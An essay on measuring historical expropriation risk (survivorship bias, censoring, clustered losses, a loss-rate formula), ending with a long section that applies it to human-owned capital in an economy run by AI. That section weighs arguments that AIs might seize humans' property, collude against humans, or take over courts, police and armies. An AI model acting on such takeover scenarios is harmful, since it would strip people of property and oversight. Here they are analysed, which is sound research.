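Suppose a historian takes 100 estates from a list made in 1850 and follows them to 1900. The state expropriates 20. Another 30 end because the owners sell, spend the money or die without heirs, and 50 are still in the same families. If the 50 estates that ended lasted an average of 22 years after 1850, they contribute 1,100 owner-years, and the 50 that remain contribute 2,500. The yearly expropriation rate is 20 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.56 percent.

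The definition of loss affects the estimate. Under this rule, British bondholders count as having suffered a loss between 1913 and 1920, when their real wealth fell by 61 percent, but American bondholders, whose wealth fell by 45 percent, do not. The ten-year limit excludes slow inflation, which would otherwise eventually turn almost every claim to a fixed sum into a loss. The historian should report that slow decline separately.

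Some estimates count only total losses. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay for donors deciding how long to keep their money invested, leaves out partial losses on the grounds that an investor who keeps something can earn the rest back. It therefore excludes cases such as the American government forcing citizens to sell it their gold below the market price. One reader objected that two chances of losing half are roughly as bad as one chance of losing everything. The reader seems closer to the truth for people who live off their capital, because half a fortune may not be enough to live on.

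### Owners whose story is incomplete

The historian can't leave out the 50 families that still held their estates in 1900, even though they may have lost them in 1901. Without them, she would divide 20 losses by 1,100 owner-years and get an annual loss rate of 1.8 percent, more than three times the correct rate. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) demonstrates the error with simulated patients whose median survival was 25 years. Dropping everyone who was still alive when the study ended cut the estimated median to 22 years.

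Counting unfinished cases as failures is just as misleading. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100. Dividing 14 by 900 gives a survival rate of less than 2 percent, but the 900 include constitutions too recent to have reached 100, such as any written in 1950.

Lists that begin with old owners cause the opposite error. When royal officials surveyed the English monasteries in 1535, St Augustine's Abbey was more than 900 years old. If a historian counts each monastery's years from its foundation, that abbey adds nine centuries without a loss. But the years before 1535 look safe only because the survey omits monasteries that had already closed, including those Cardinal Wolsey closed in the 1520s. The historian should instead count every monastery's years from 1535.

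Alligon and colleagues give the example of a study that found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But an actor has to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that adjusted for this found no significant difference.

Historians can still use estates that were already old when they were listed, if they know how old the estates were. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* finds that patients who join a study long after their diagnosis don't distort the results, provided that researchers know the date of diagnosis and allow for the delay. Likewise, to find out whether old estates are safer than new ones, historians need the founding dates as well as the date of the list.

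The 30 estates that ended in other ways contribute owner-years only until they end. At 0.56 percent a year, an owner who never sold and always had an heir would have faced a 24 percent chance of expropriation in fifty years. The state expropriated only 20 percent of the original group, because some estates ended in other ways before it might have taken them. The higher figure is the right one for someone who means to keep his property, and the lower one for a historian describing what became of the whole group.

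Confusing the two can cause large errors. Alligon and colleagues cite researchers who estimated what share of stem-cell transplant patients would relapse within five years. The estimate was 52 percent when they treated patients who had died as though they could still relapse, and 32 percent when they didn't.

This method assumes that the owners who drop out faced the same danger as those who stay. Russian nobles who sold in a hurry after peasants burned manor houses in 1905 did so because they expected to lose their land. If the historian records these as ordinary sales, ownership in Russia will look safer than it was. The historian also needs a rule for inheritance. When four children split an estate, each has only a quarter of the fortune to live on, but nobody has expropriated it, so it is best to record this as a division and not as a loss.

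### One revolution, thousands of losses

In September 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany took about 7,000 estates. If a historian counts these as 7,000 independent losses, her estimated loss rate will look much more precise than it is, because one decision caused them all and her sample is closer to one regime than to 7,000 estates.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If a sample contains *n* owners in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between the fates of two owners in the same group, the sample is worth only

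*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent owners. Take 10,000 landlords, 1,000 in each of ten countries. If their fates are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the sample really is worth 10,000. If *r* is 0.1 it is worth about 99, and if *r* is 0.5 it is worth about 20. If every country's landlords stand or fall together, it is worth ten. Adding more landlords from the same ten countries hardly helps.

Even regimes don't fall independently of each other. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates the beginning and end of more than 1,900 regimes. In a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 percent of regimes broke down. In 1848 about 20 percent did, and the rate was almost as high in the years just after each world war.

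A historian can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole countries instead of individual owners. She can also recalculate the rate without one war or revolution to see how much it depends on that event. The loss rate for the 23 stock markets of 1900 falls to zero if both Communist revolutions are left out.

### Three centuries without a confiscation

Britain has had no general confiscation of private property for about 330 years. Jacobite rebels lost their estates in the eighteenth century, but as a punishment for rebellion. A country with a small yearly risk of general confiscation could easily go that long without one, so dividing zero losses by 330 years doesn't show that the risk is zero.

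Drug researchers face the same difficulty when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three. If none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For Britain, if the yearly chance of a confiscation is *h*, the chance of 330 years without one is (1 − *h*)³³⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *h* is about 3/330, or 0.9 percent.

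A general confiscation would have hit all British owners together, so *n* should be about 330, the number of chances Britain has had to confiscate. Using the number of owners, which is in the millions, would wrongly make the limit almost zero.

If owners lose their property at a rate of 0.9 percent a year, an owner has a 40 percent chance of keeping it for a century. That is the highest rate that Britain's record doesn't rule out at the usual standard of evidence, and the true rate is probably much lower. But three centuries of safety, considered alone, can't show that an owner is more likely than not to keep his property for another hundred years.

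The bound also assumes that someone chose Britain without knowing its history, but people usually cite Britain because its record is clean. Suppose someone searched twenty countries for one with a clean record. If each had a yearly risk of 1.8 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance that at least one got through 330 years. The upper limit on the yearly risk is then 1.8 percent, and at that rate an owner has a 16 percent chance of lasting a century.

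Other countries' records make such high rates unlikely, at least for shareholders. If all 23 markets of 1900 had faced a yearly risk of 0.9 percent, only about eight would be expected to survive the next 116 years, and at 1.8 percent only about three. Actually, 21 survived. Li and Xu raised the same kind of objection to the idea that survival explains high American returns.

British lenders have a worse record than British landowners. If the bondholders' losses up to 1920 count as one event in 330 years, the best estimate of their risk of loss is 0.3 percent a year, and the upper limit is about 1.4 percent. At that limit, 24 percent of lenders would survive a century.

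### Splitting the rate in two

An owner can lose his property because his protector falls, or while the protector is still in power. Let *p* be the chance that the protector falls in a given year, *b* the chance that the owner loses his property if it does, and *a* the yearly loss rate while it stands. Then

*h* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

Suppose the protector has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, 70 percent of owners lose their property when it does, and 0.2 percent lose their property in a normal year. Then an owner's yearly chance of losing the property, *h*, is 0.198 percent plus 0.7 percent, or about 0.9 percent, and 41 percent of owners keep their property for a century. If only 30 percent lose their property when the protector falls, *h* is about 0.5 percent and 61 percent keep it for a century.

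Losses can come long after the protector has gone. India abolished the princes' privy purses 24 years after the British left, so a historian who stopped looking after five years would have estimated *b* as zero. She has to decide how many years to track owners after their protector falls, and then assign any loss in that period to the year of the fall.

### How often protectors fall

Researchers have measured how long constitutions, regimes and states last, and each measure gives a different value for *p*.

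Constitutions last the shortest time. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton followed 792 constitutional systems that began after 1789. Half had ended by age 18 and only 19 percent survived to 50, which implies a failure rate of 3 to 4 percent a year. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of nineteen years. But replacing a constitution often doesn't affect owners. Sweden replaced a 165-year-old constitution in 1974 without confiscating anyone's estate, and the Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844 while its government stayed authoritarian for nearly all of that time. Elkins and his co-authors find that only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime.

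The regime changes in Djuve and her co-authors' data are also an imprecise measure of the risk to owners, because they include any substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders, such as extending the vote from men to all adults. By this standard, Sweden has had seven regimes since 1789. That is six changes in 227 years, or 2.6 percent a year, and none of them led to a general confiscation.

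States and empires last much longer. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) finds that 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, which implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.3 percent. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 41 ancient empires found an average of about 220 years, or 0.45 percent a year. But a landlord can lose his protector without the state disappearing, as Peru's landlords did in 1968, so these rates probably understate his risk.

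Estimated failure rates may also be too low because of survivorship bias. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states over five millennia (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). But states that collapsed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, which would make young states look more durable than they were.

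Wand (2024) tested this explanation in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*. He assumed that a state's risk of ending never changes with age, but that short-lived states are less likely to get into the databases. One of the two databases records states mostly at hundred-year intervals, so it can easily miss those that began and ended in between. Historians may also classify a brief state as an uprising. Wand's example is the eleven-year English republic, which sold the royalists' land. His model fits one database essentially as well as Scheffer and colleagues' model does, and the other only slightly worse. He doesn't claim to have refuted them, but his result means nobody can yet tell real ageing from missing records.

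The value of *b* depends on which measure of *p* the historian uses. If she counts every new constitution as the fall of a protector, she will find many falls, most of them harmless to owners, whereas if she counts only conquests and revolutions, she will find few, many of them ruinous. Either measure can work if she estimates *b* from the same kind of event. If she instead combines the death rate of constitutions, about 3.5 percent, with the Bolsheviks' seizure of all the landlords' land, a landowner's chance of lasting a century comes out at about 2 percent. This is far too low as a general rule, because only a little over a third of countries have redistributed land since 1900.

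### Ranges from the cases

We can estimate *p* and *b* together from some of the owners whose fates historians have traced. Seven of the 23 countries with stock markets in 1900 had lost their monarchies by 1950, a rate of about 0.7 percent a year, and shareholders lost everything in two of those seven. Six of the eight great powers of 1914 were defeated or had their governments overthrown within 36 years, a rate of about 3.8 percent a year, and domestic lenders lost nearly everything in all six.

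Judging by Yorkshire and the Eure, landowners lost about 13 percent of their land after the revolutions in England and France. Communists in Russia and eastern Germany took almost all of the landowners' land. There is no good estimate of *p* for landowners, so the table keeps the illustrative 1 percent.

The loss rate in normal years is the hardest to measure. For shareholders, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* suggests 0.1 percent a year for all expropriation, including the targeting of particular people, though its author suspects this is too high. English monasteries suffered one general confiscation in the 470 years after the Norman Conquest, under a sitting king, or about 0.2 percent a year. British lenders suffered one large loss in 330 years, or 0.3 percent a year.

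| Owners | *p* | *b* | *a* | *h* | Last 50 years | Last 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, if states fall as rarely as empires | 0.3% | 29% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 91% | 83% |
| Shareholders, at the rate of 1900–1950 | 0.7% | 29% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 86% | 74% |
| Landowners, if revolutions resemble those in England and France | 1% | 13% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 85% | 72% |
| Landowners, if Communists take over | 1% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 55% | 30% |
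| Domestic lenders, at the rate of 1914–1950 | 3.8% | 100% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 12% | 2% |

The row for lenders is probably too pessimistic because it assumes a century as violent as 1914 to 1950. The rows for shareholders count only the loss of a whole market and the targeting of particular people, and leave out crashes that cost more than half of a portfolio's value. For a landowner who thinks a future revolution has an even chance of being Communist, *b* is about 56 percent, which gives him a 47 percent chance of lasting a century.

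Foreign lenders don't fit the formula well, since it is unclear who protects them. Graf von Luckner and colleagues find that the median loss per default is 42 percent, and that in the worst quarter of cases it is 79 percent or more. So between a quarter and a half of defaults cost creditors more than half of their money, which counts as a loss under the rule used here.

### Whether age makes a fortune safer

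Defenders of the old-fortunes argument can reasonably reply that if fragile fortunes disappear early, those that have lasted for centuries should be sturdier than average and so have a lower future loss rate.

This can happen even if no owner ever becomes safer. Suppose that of 1,000 new owners, 500 are sturdy and face a loss rate of 0.2 percent a year, while 500 are fragile and face 3 percent. Nobody can tell the two groups apart at the start.

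| Years since the start | Sturdy owners left | Fragile owners left | Average yearly loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 452 | 109 | 0.74% |
| 100 | 409 | 24 | 0.35% |
| 200 | 335 | 1 | 0.21% |

The average rate falls by almost nine-tenths in two centuries, although each owner's risk never changes. Demographers call such differences in risk "frailty". *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health in medieval London, warns that these differences, when hidden, can make patterns of death hard to interpret.

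The heir to a 200-year-old fortune in this example can reasonably expect a loss rate of about 0.21 percent a year, because his family is almost certainly one of the sturdy ones. A new owner who uses that rate will expect an 81 percent chance of lasting a century, but his real chance is 43 percent because he doesn't know which group he is in. He could improve on that estimate only if he knew what made the sturdy owners sturdy and could tell whether he shared it.

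The reply also holds only for dangers that affect some owners more than others. Bad harvests and foolish heirs remove weak estates year by year, so an old estate can probably withstand them. A law that takes every estate at once doesn't remove the weak ones beforehand, so an estate's age doesn't show that it could survive such a law. St Augustine's Abbey had outlasted many weaker religious houses by 1535, but it closed within five years along with nearly all the others.

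If protectors became safer with age, old fortunes would have another advantage, but the evidence is mixed. Ciliberti finds that an empire's risk of collapse doesn't depend on its age, while Scheffer and his co-authors find that a state's risk rises at first. Constitutions seem to become safer, though mostly after about fifty years. Some of that could also come from grouping fragile constitutions with durable ones. Constitutions last 12 years on average in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe, so most of the fragile ones end early and those that remain are more durable.

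### Which owners to compare

The first and hardest step is choosing a reference class. A British landowner can be grouped with other British landowners, who have had no general confiscation in 330 years, or with landowners everywhere. More than a third of countries have redistributed land since 1900, a rate of about 0.4 percent a year. Neither class is obviously right. British landowners resemble him more closely, but their record comes from a single state. The larger class includes many independent events, though in countries quite unlike his.

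The historian can combine the two by starting with the rate for the wider class and adjusting it with the British record. A rate of 0.4 percent a year is one loss in 250 years. If she gives that rate the same weight as 250 years of British history, she has one loss in 250 years plus none in the 330 years of the British record, or one in 580. That is about 0.17 percent a year, which gives a landowner an 84 percent chance of lasting a century.

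The weight she gives the wider class depends on her judgement of how much countries differ. If she thinks they differ a lot, she should give it less weight, and the estimate will fall. If she picked Britain because of its clean record, she should count fewer than 330 of its years, and the estimate will move back towards 0.4 percent.

A narrower class is legitimate if it is defined by traits that people could have observed beforehand and that are related to the risk. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, are especially likely to lose their independence because each rival fears that the other will take them. An Estonian landlord in 1910, with Germany on one side and the centre of Russia on the other, would have had good reason to leave Britain out of his comparison. It would also be reasonable to use a separate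 class for owners who receive fixed payments in money, or who differ in religion or nationality from those in power.

Some narrow classes leave out the losses. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* notes that Russia and China were both "emerging" markets, and concludes that the risk in developed countries must be below 0.05 percent a year. But even if all 21 other markets counted as developed and independent, by the rule of three, zero losses would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.12 percent. A Jewish family in Berlin in 1932 would also have learned little about its own risk from the average for rich countries.

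The same essay quotes a failure rate of half a percent a year for foundations intended to last, counting those that drifted from their founders' purposes as failures. The figure comes from what the economist Philip Trammell described as a "cursory look" at institutions from the past thousand years. Foundations that failed early are harder to find, so the true rate could well be higher.

### What would narrow the range

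Lists of owners from more countries would help most. A hundred owners from each of fifty countries would be far more useful than 5,000 from one. The British land survey of the 1870s would be a good model. Registers of waqfs, the perpetual charities of the Islamic world, could show how endowments fared under very different rulers. The lists should also be close together in time, so that they don't miss owners who lasted only a few years.

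For each owner, the historian would need to know how his ownership ended, what he received for his property, and who people at the time thought protected him. Without the last of these, she can estimate *h* but not split it into its parts, and an owner whose protector is unusually weak or strong will not know how to adjust it.

A historian would need 1,500 independent years without a single loss to bring the upper limit on the risk down from 0.9 to 0.2 percent a year. Britain's record alone would not be that long until about the year 3200. Ten countries with records since the 1870s would be enough now if none had suffered a confiscation and their histories were independent, but two world wars hit most of the likely candidates at the same time.

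## What the record implies for owners of AI-era capital

People who hope to live off capital once AI does the work would be passive owners like the shareholders of 1900, except that they could not go back to work if they lost their capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that once machines can do every job, nearly all income will come from capital, and nearly all capital will eventually belong to the heirs of whoever was richest at the start and saved the most. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would have nothing to live on without help.

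Trammell and Patel write that their aim is "just to explore what follows" from this picture, and they do not argue that ownership will last. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists their assumptions, including that humans keep holding most of the capital and that private property stays safe indefinitely.

### Why AIs might spare idle owners

Guive Assadi makes a detailed case for the security of ownership in *The case for AI property rights*. He would let AIs earn wages and own land and shares, so that they had something to lose if property became unsafe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have legal rights, so that AIs and humans can make many small trades that benefit both. Assadi told Filan that Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes AIs will want human labour, while his own would work even if humans were "pure rentiers".

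He mainly argues that each AI would fear being the next to lose its property. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. If B and C took humans' property because humans no longer produced anything, A would expect the same treatment once it became obsolete. C might never become obsolete, but it would still want A and B to work for it, and they might strike or demand higher pay if property looked unsafe.

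Filan objects that AIs could agree to take only from the idle. Assadi replies that such a rule would threaten every AI that expected to still have savings when it stopped being useful. Filan also argues that C could destroy A and run copies of itself on A's computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answers that A could wreck the computers first. He adds that small, cheap models may always suit simple jobs, in which case C would end up having to build such models again.

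History partly supports this argument. Seizures did spread, but mostly to owners who resembled the previous victims. In England, for example, the Crown seized the property of the monasteries and then of the chantries, but did not go on to take the gentry's land.

An AI that expected to become obsolete might well be alarmed by a rule against idle owners, but it need not fear one that applied only to humans. Governments have treated people who held identical shares differently because of who they were, as Germany did with Jewish shareholders in the 1930s and Russia did with foreign ones in 2022. Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since most of the ways the world could be divided never lead to war. But he thinks the division between humans and AIs would become much more obvious if humans kept AIs as slaves.

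Assadi also argues that mass expropriation ruins the economy of whoever carries it out. By his figures, Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent after the Bolsheviks took power, though war contributed too. But the Bolsheviks took grain and businesses from people who worked as well as from people who didn't. Lenin was able to repair some of the damage by allowing private trade again in 1921, without returning the landlords' estates or the shareholders' banks.

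In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mostly wants low prices and protection from theft. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time if the robots used the same law with them as they used among themselves. Japan's experience partly supports him, since the government kept paying the samurai's bonds after merchants and banks had acquired many of them.

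The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares humans to retirees in *Give AIs a stake in the future*. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people, and says they accept this because breaking the law or emigrating would be more trouble. He adds that this might change at a tax rate of 99 percent. But American retirees can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. AIs would have a similar reason to support humans only if they expected to become obsolete.

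Hanson suggests in *Chalmers Reply #2* that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and says there are "many successful historical analogies" for such contracts. The Fuggerei is a good one, because its residents still pray for the founder's family. But English chantries were contracts of the same kind, and Parliament cancelled more than 2,000 of them at once.

### What conquerors left behind

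Assadi cites historical evidence that conquerors seldom took everything, even from people with far weaker technology. The Indian royal houses he cites kept their lands until 1948, but India took Hyderabad that year, thirteen months after the British left.

The princes of 1947 were also survivors of an earlier selection, because the British had annexed many other Indian states, including Punjab in 1849 and Awadh in 1856. A list of India's rulers in 1750 would give a much lower survival rate than the 1947 list.

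Assadi's Mexican examples have the same problem. Moctezuma's heirs were the Aztec nobles whom Spain chose to pay. The city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, as he says, but it had supplied Cortés with thousands of soldiers.

He also tells how the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese go on working and tax them instead. This is good evidence that conquerors spare people who produce something, but unlike those farmers, a person living on dividends from an automated economy would not be producing anything.

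The Cherokees lost their land despite being productive. Thomas Jefferson wanted them to adopt modern farming and give up the land it didn't require in a half-forced sale. Assadi thinks the farming might have required a tenth of their territory. The Cherokees did adopt it, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because it left other tribes with no reason to trust the United States. He may be right, but the risk to owners includes irrational takings too, such as land reforms that reduced the harvest.

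Assadi thinks Tasmania is the one clear case in which it was rational for one group to take everything from another. British settlers there met people who had been isolated for about 10,000 years. The gap in technology was enormous, and the two groups had never shared a legal system. He expects AIs to develop gradually inside human institutions, so their relationship with humans would be more like that of a large company with a small one.

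Assadi's argument therefore depends on the speed of change. If a single AI quickly became able to do everything for itself, it would have no other agents to reassure. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. Anyone who thinks it much more likely has less reason to take comfort from his examples.

### How much an owner can afford to lose

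Assadi is mainly answering people who fear that AI will kill everyone, so it matters a great deal to his argument that conquerors seldom take everything. He told Filan that he expects wars and revolutions to continue and to cost some people their property. He put the risk of extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Those figures don't include outcomes in which people survive but lose most of what they own.

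For someone with no other income, it is not enough that a loss is "not total", because even a partial loss can leave too little to live on. Suppose a household has $1 million, earns 5 percent on it and needs $30,000 a year. It can lose 40 percent of its capital and still get by. If it kept only 3 percent, the share of value that Peruvian landlords kept when their land was taken, it would have $1,500 a year. A household that also earned $30,000 in wages could lose all its capital and still pay its bills.

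Work has also let families recover after losing their wealth. The grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite did well because they studied and found good jobs, but full automation would remove that option. Trammell and Patel conclude that a family that spent its capital in such an economy could almost never rebuild it, and the same would be true of a family that lost its capital to a government.

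Very fast growth would make partial losses easier to bear. If American shares rose a thousandfold, as Patel imagines, a household that then lost 99 percent of its holding would still have ten times what it started with. That helps only if the things people need stay affordable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive while the economy boomed.

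### Dilution

Humans could also end up owning very little of the economy without anyone taking anything from them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He writes that landed aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, but became a minor force within 100 to 200 years, even where the change was peaceful.

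The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners knew little about. Buying a share of everything would have protected them, but Millidge thinks this is very hard because most of the growth in such periods comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily buy into. Trammell and Patel see a similar trend now, with private firms' share of American corporate capital rising from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

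Even small losses to AIs compound over repeated rounds of growth. Suppose humans own everything at first, 1 percent of what their capital earns in each round goes to AIs, and the AIs keep whatever their own capital earns. If each round dwarfs the wealth that existed before it, humans own 99 percent after one round and about 37 percent after a hundred. Millidge thinks that existing owners usually capture less than half of the new wealth. If they captured half in each round, they would own about a thousandth of all wealth after ten rounds.

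Owners can grow richer even as their share of total capital shrinks. If human capital grew by 10 percent a year while all capital grew by 15 percent, humans would be about 117 times as rich after fifty years but would own only 11 percent of the total. Millidge expects people to live much better during this period than they do now. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* makes the same point about the aristocrats, many of whom prospered because most industrial wealth did not come at their expense. British landed families fit this pattern fairly well, since many kept their estates while factory owners overtook them in wealth.

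Dilution takes away neither title nor real value, so it doesn't count in the yearly loss rate, but it could affect how safe the remaining property is. Mowshowitz expects that if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough, AIs will take it while respecting each other's property, because powerless groups with a large share of the wealth have often been targets. On that view, dilution would make humans safer by shrinking their share. But India abolished its princes' privy purses although they cost it very little, so being a small expense is not much protection.

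Assadi's remedy would speed up the dilution of humans' share of property. He accepts that AIs with property rights would earn more than humans, invest the money and eventually control most property. He thinks this would happen anyway unless nobody built such AIs, and that a peaceful decline in humans' share is much better than a war over it.

### Who would enforce title

Assadi observes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he could never understand its contracts or software. The man is safe largely because Amazon does not run the courts or the police, and a government stronger than Amazon would punish it for stealing his cart. Human owners would need something equally strong to restrain AIs, or a government that still had its own reasons to protect the owners.

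Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Citizens paid the taxes and staffed the offices, and soldiers and police officers could refuse an order. If AI firms paid most of the taxes, and AI systems did the work of police, armies and courts, a government could neglect its citizens at much less risk to itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone else.

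According to Mowshowitz's summary of his response to Trammell and Patel, Jan Kulveit expects humans' share of capital and useful military force to fall to zero, and expects them then to lose control of the state. A reader of Patel's essay made a broader historical claim, that groups that lost all their economic power but kept political power "seem rare or nonexistent". British landowners are a partial exception. They dominated the House of Lords, which could block any law until 1911, decades after industry had overtaken farming. After they lost that power, they faced heavy death duties.

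Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI might put dangerous weapons within many people's reach, and they think a society could, with some imagination, keep enough of that power widely spread to give everyone a say. Widespread power to destroy seems a poor foundation for secure property. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment that engineered diseases threaten humans much more than they threaten a state run on machines, and that such a state would then have a reason to want fewer humans at large.

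Some critics of the claim that ownership is secure cite the senators of the western Roman Empire. The senators bought out many small farmers, and under Diocletian and Constantine imperial law tied many of their tenants to the land. But the senators left the fighting to others, including many Germanic soldiers, and by the eighth century new military and church elites had replaced them as the ruling class. The critics expect AI to similarly defend today's owners at first and then displace them.

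The senators' fall from the ruling class illustrates the danger of leaving force to somebody else, but it is weak evidence about property. Senators could lose their place in the ruling class without losing their estates, and no full list of those estates survives to show how many they kept. Some families in Gaul joined the new order as bishops. The change also took several centuries, and a present-day owner might be satisfied with security that lasted that long.

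For now, national governments protect AI capital, but they can also threaten it. During the American government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, Patel wrote that the government had "way more leverage over private companies than we realized". For example, it controls permits for the new power generation that data centres need.

In the formula for the yearly loss rate, *h* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, *p* is the chance that the protector falls, *a* is the loss rate while the protector stands, and *b* is the share of owners who lose everything after a fall. Governments with AI police might be much harder to overthrow, which would lower *p*, but they might also need owners less, which would raise *a*. If *p* were only 0.1 percent and *b* were 29 percent, but *a* rose to 1 percent, an owner would have a 60 percent chance of keeping title for fifty years, compared with 86 percent for shareholders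 at the rates of 1900 to 1950.

### One protector for everyone

An investor in 1900 could own shares in 23 countries, and a lender could hold the bonds of dozens of governments. Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and an owner loses all the property it protected when it does. An owner who depends on one government has about a 40 percent chance of losing everything within fifty years. If he instead divides his property equally among ten governments whose failures are independent, he loses the same share on average, but his chance of losing everything falls to about one in 11,000.

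Owners of AI capital may find it hard to spread their risk this way. Most of the leading AI firms are in the United States and China. If AI systems enforced the law everywhere, and many of them were copies of a few models, a change in how those models treated human property could affect every country at once. Owning shares in a Swiss company as well as an American one would then add little protection.

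Having many different AIs would make any single AI's decision less dangerous, but it would also create more chances for one to try to expropriate humans. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of trying, and that others might follow once one had succeeded. If a hundred AIs acted independently, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one tried. Assadi thinks the others might stop it to protect the system, as he says the United States should have stopped the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

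### Two assumptions

Applying the historical rates to AI capital requires assuming that its owners resemble some past group. One assumption is that governments will treat them as they treated shareholders between 1900 and 1950. A much more pessimistic assumption is that their protectors will fall as often as the great powers did between 1914 and 1950, and that whoever replaces them will treat every passive owner as the Bolsheviks treated landlords. The table keeps the loss rate in normal years at 0.1 percent under both assumptions.

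| Assumption | *p* | *b* | *h* | Keep title for 50 years | The same, if events come five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners fare like shareholders in 1900–1950 | 0.7% | 29% | 0.3% | 86% | 47% |
| Protectors fall like the great powers, and successors take everything | 3.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 14% | Almost 0% |

Both differences between the rows matter. Raising only *b* in the first row to 100 percent lowers the chance of keeping title for fifty years from 86 to 67 percent, and raising only *p* to 3.8 percent lowers it to 55 percent.

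The last column allows for the possibility that AI will pack many years of change into a few. If wars, new regimes and new kinds of wealth arrived five times as fast, fifty calendar years would carry about 250 years' worth of the old risk. Nobody knows the right multiple. Past losses did come in bursts, as they did for England's monasteries. But some dangers, such as elections, may depend on the calendar, and a government that is rapidly getting richer may have less need to take anything.

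The first row seems the better guide while people still staff the courts, the police and the armies, because governments will have much the same reasons to protect shareholders as they had in the past. The record has no good comparison for a time when people no longer fill those jobs. The second row is a guess that combines two of the worst outcomes in the record. Even the first row counts only legal title, so an owner could keep his shares and still lose most of their value.

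Citing only expropriations doesn't make the second row more likely. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that property "certainly hasn't been" robust to changes of this size. The senators, the Cherokees and the Tasmanians come to mind because they lost, just as old fortunes come to mind because they lasted. Critics also cite the French nobility, which permanently lost only about a tenth of its property in the Revolution. A list of famous expropriations would leave out the 21 stock markets of 1900 in which shareholders kept their claims.

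Oil-rich states would be a better test of Kulveit's argument than Rome is, because their governments came to depend much less on their people within living memory. A historian could list the owners of land and businesses in each country just before the oil money arrived and follow them all to the present.
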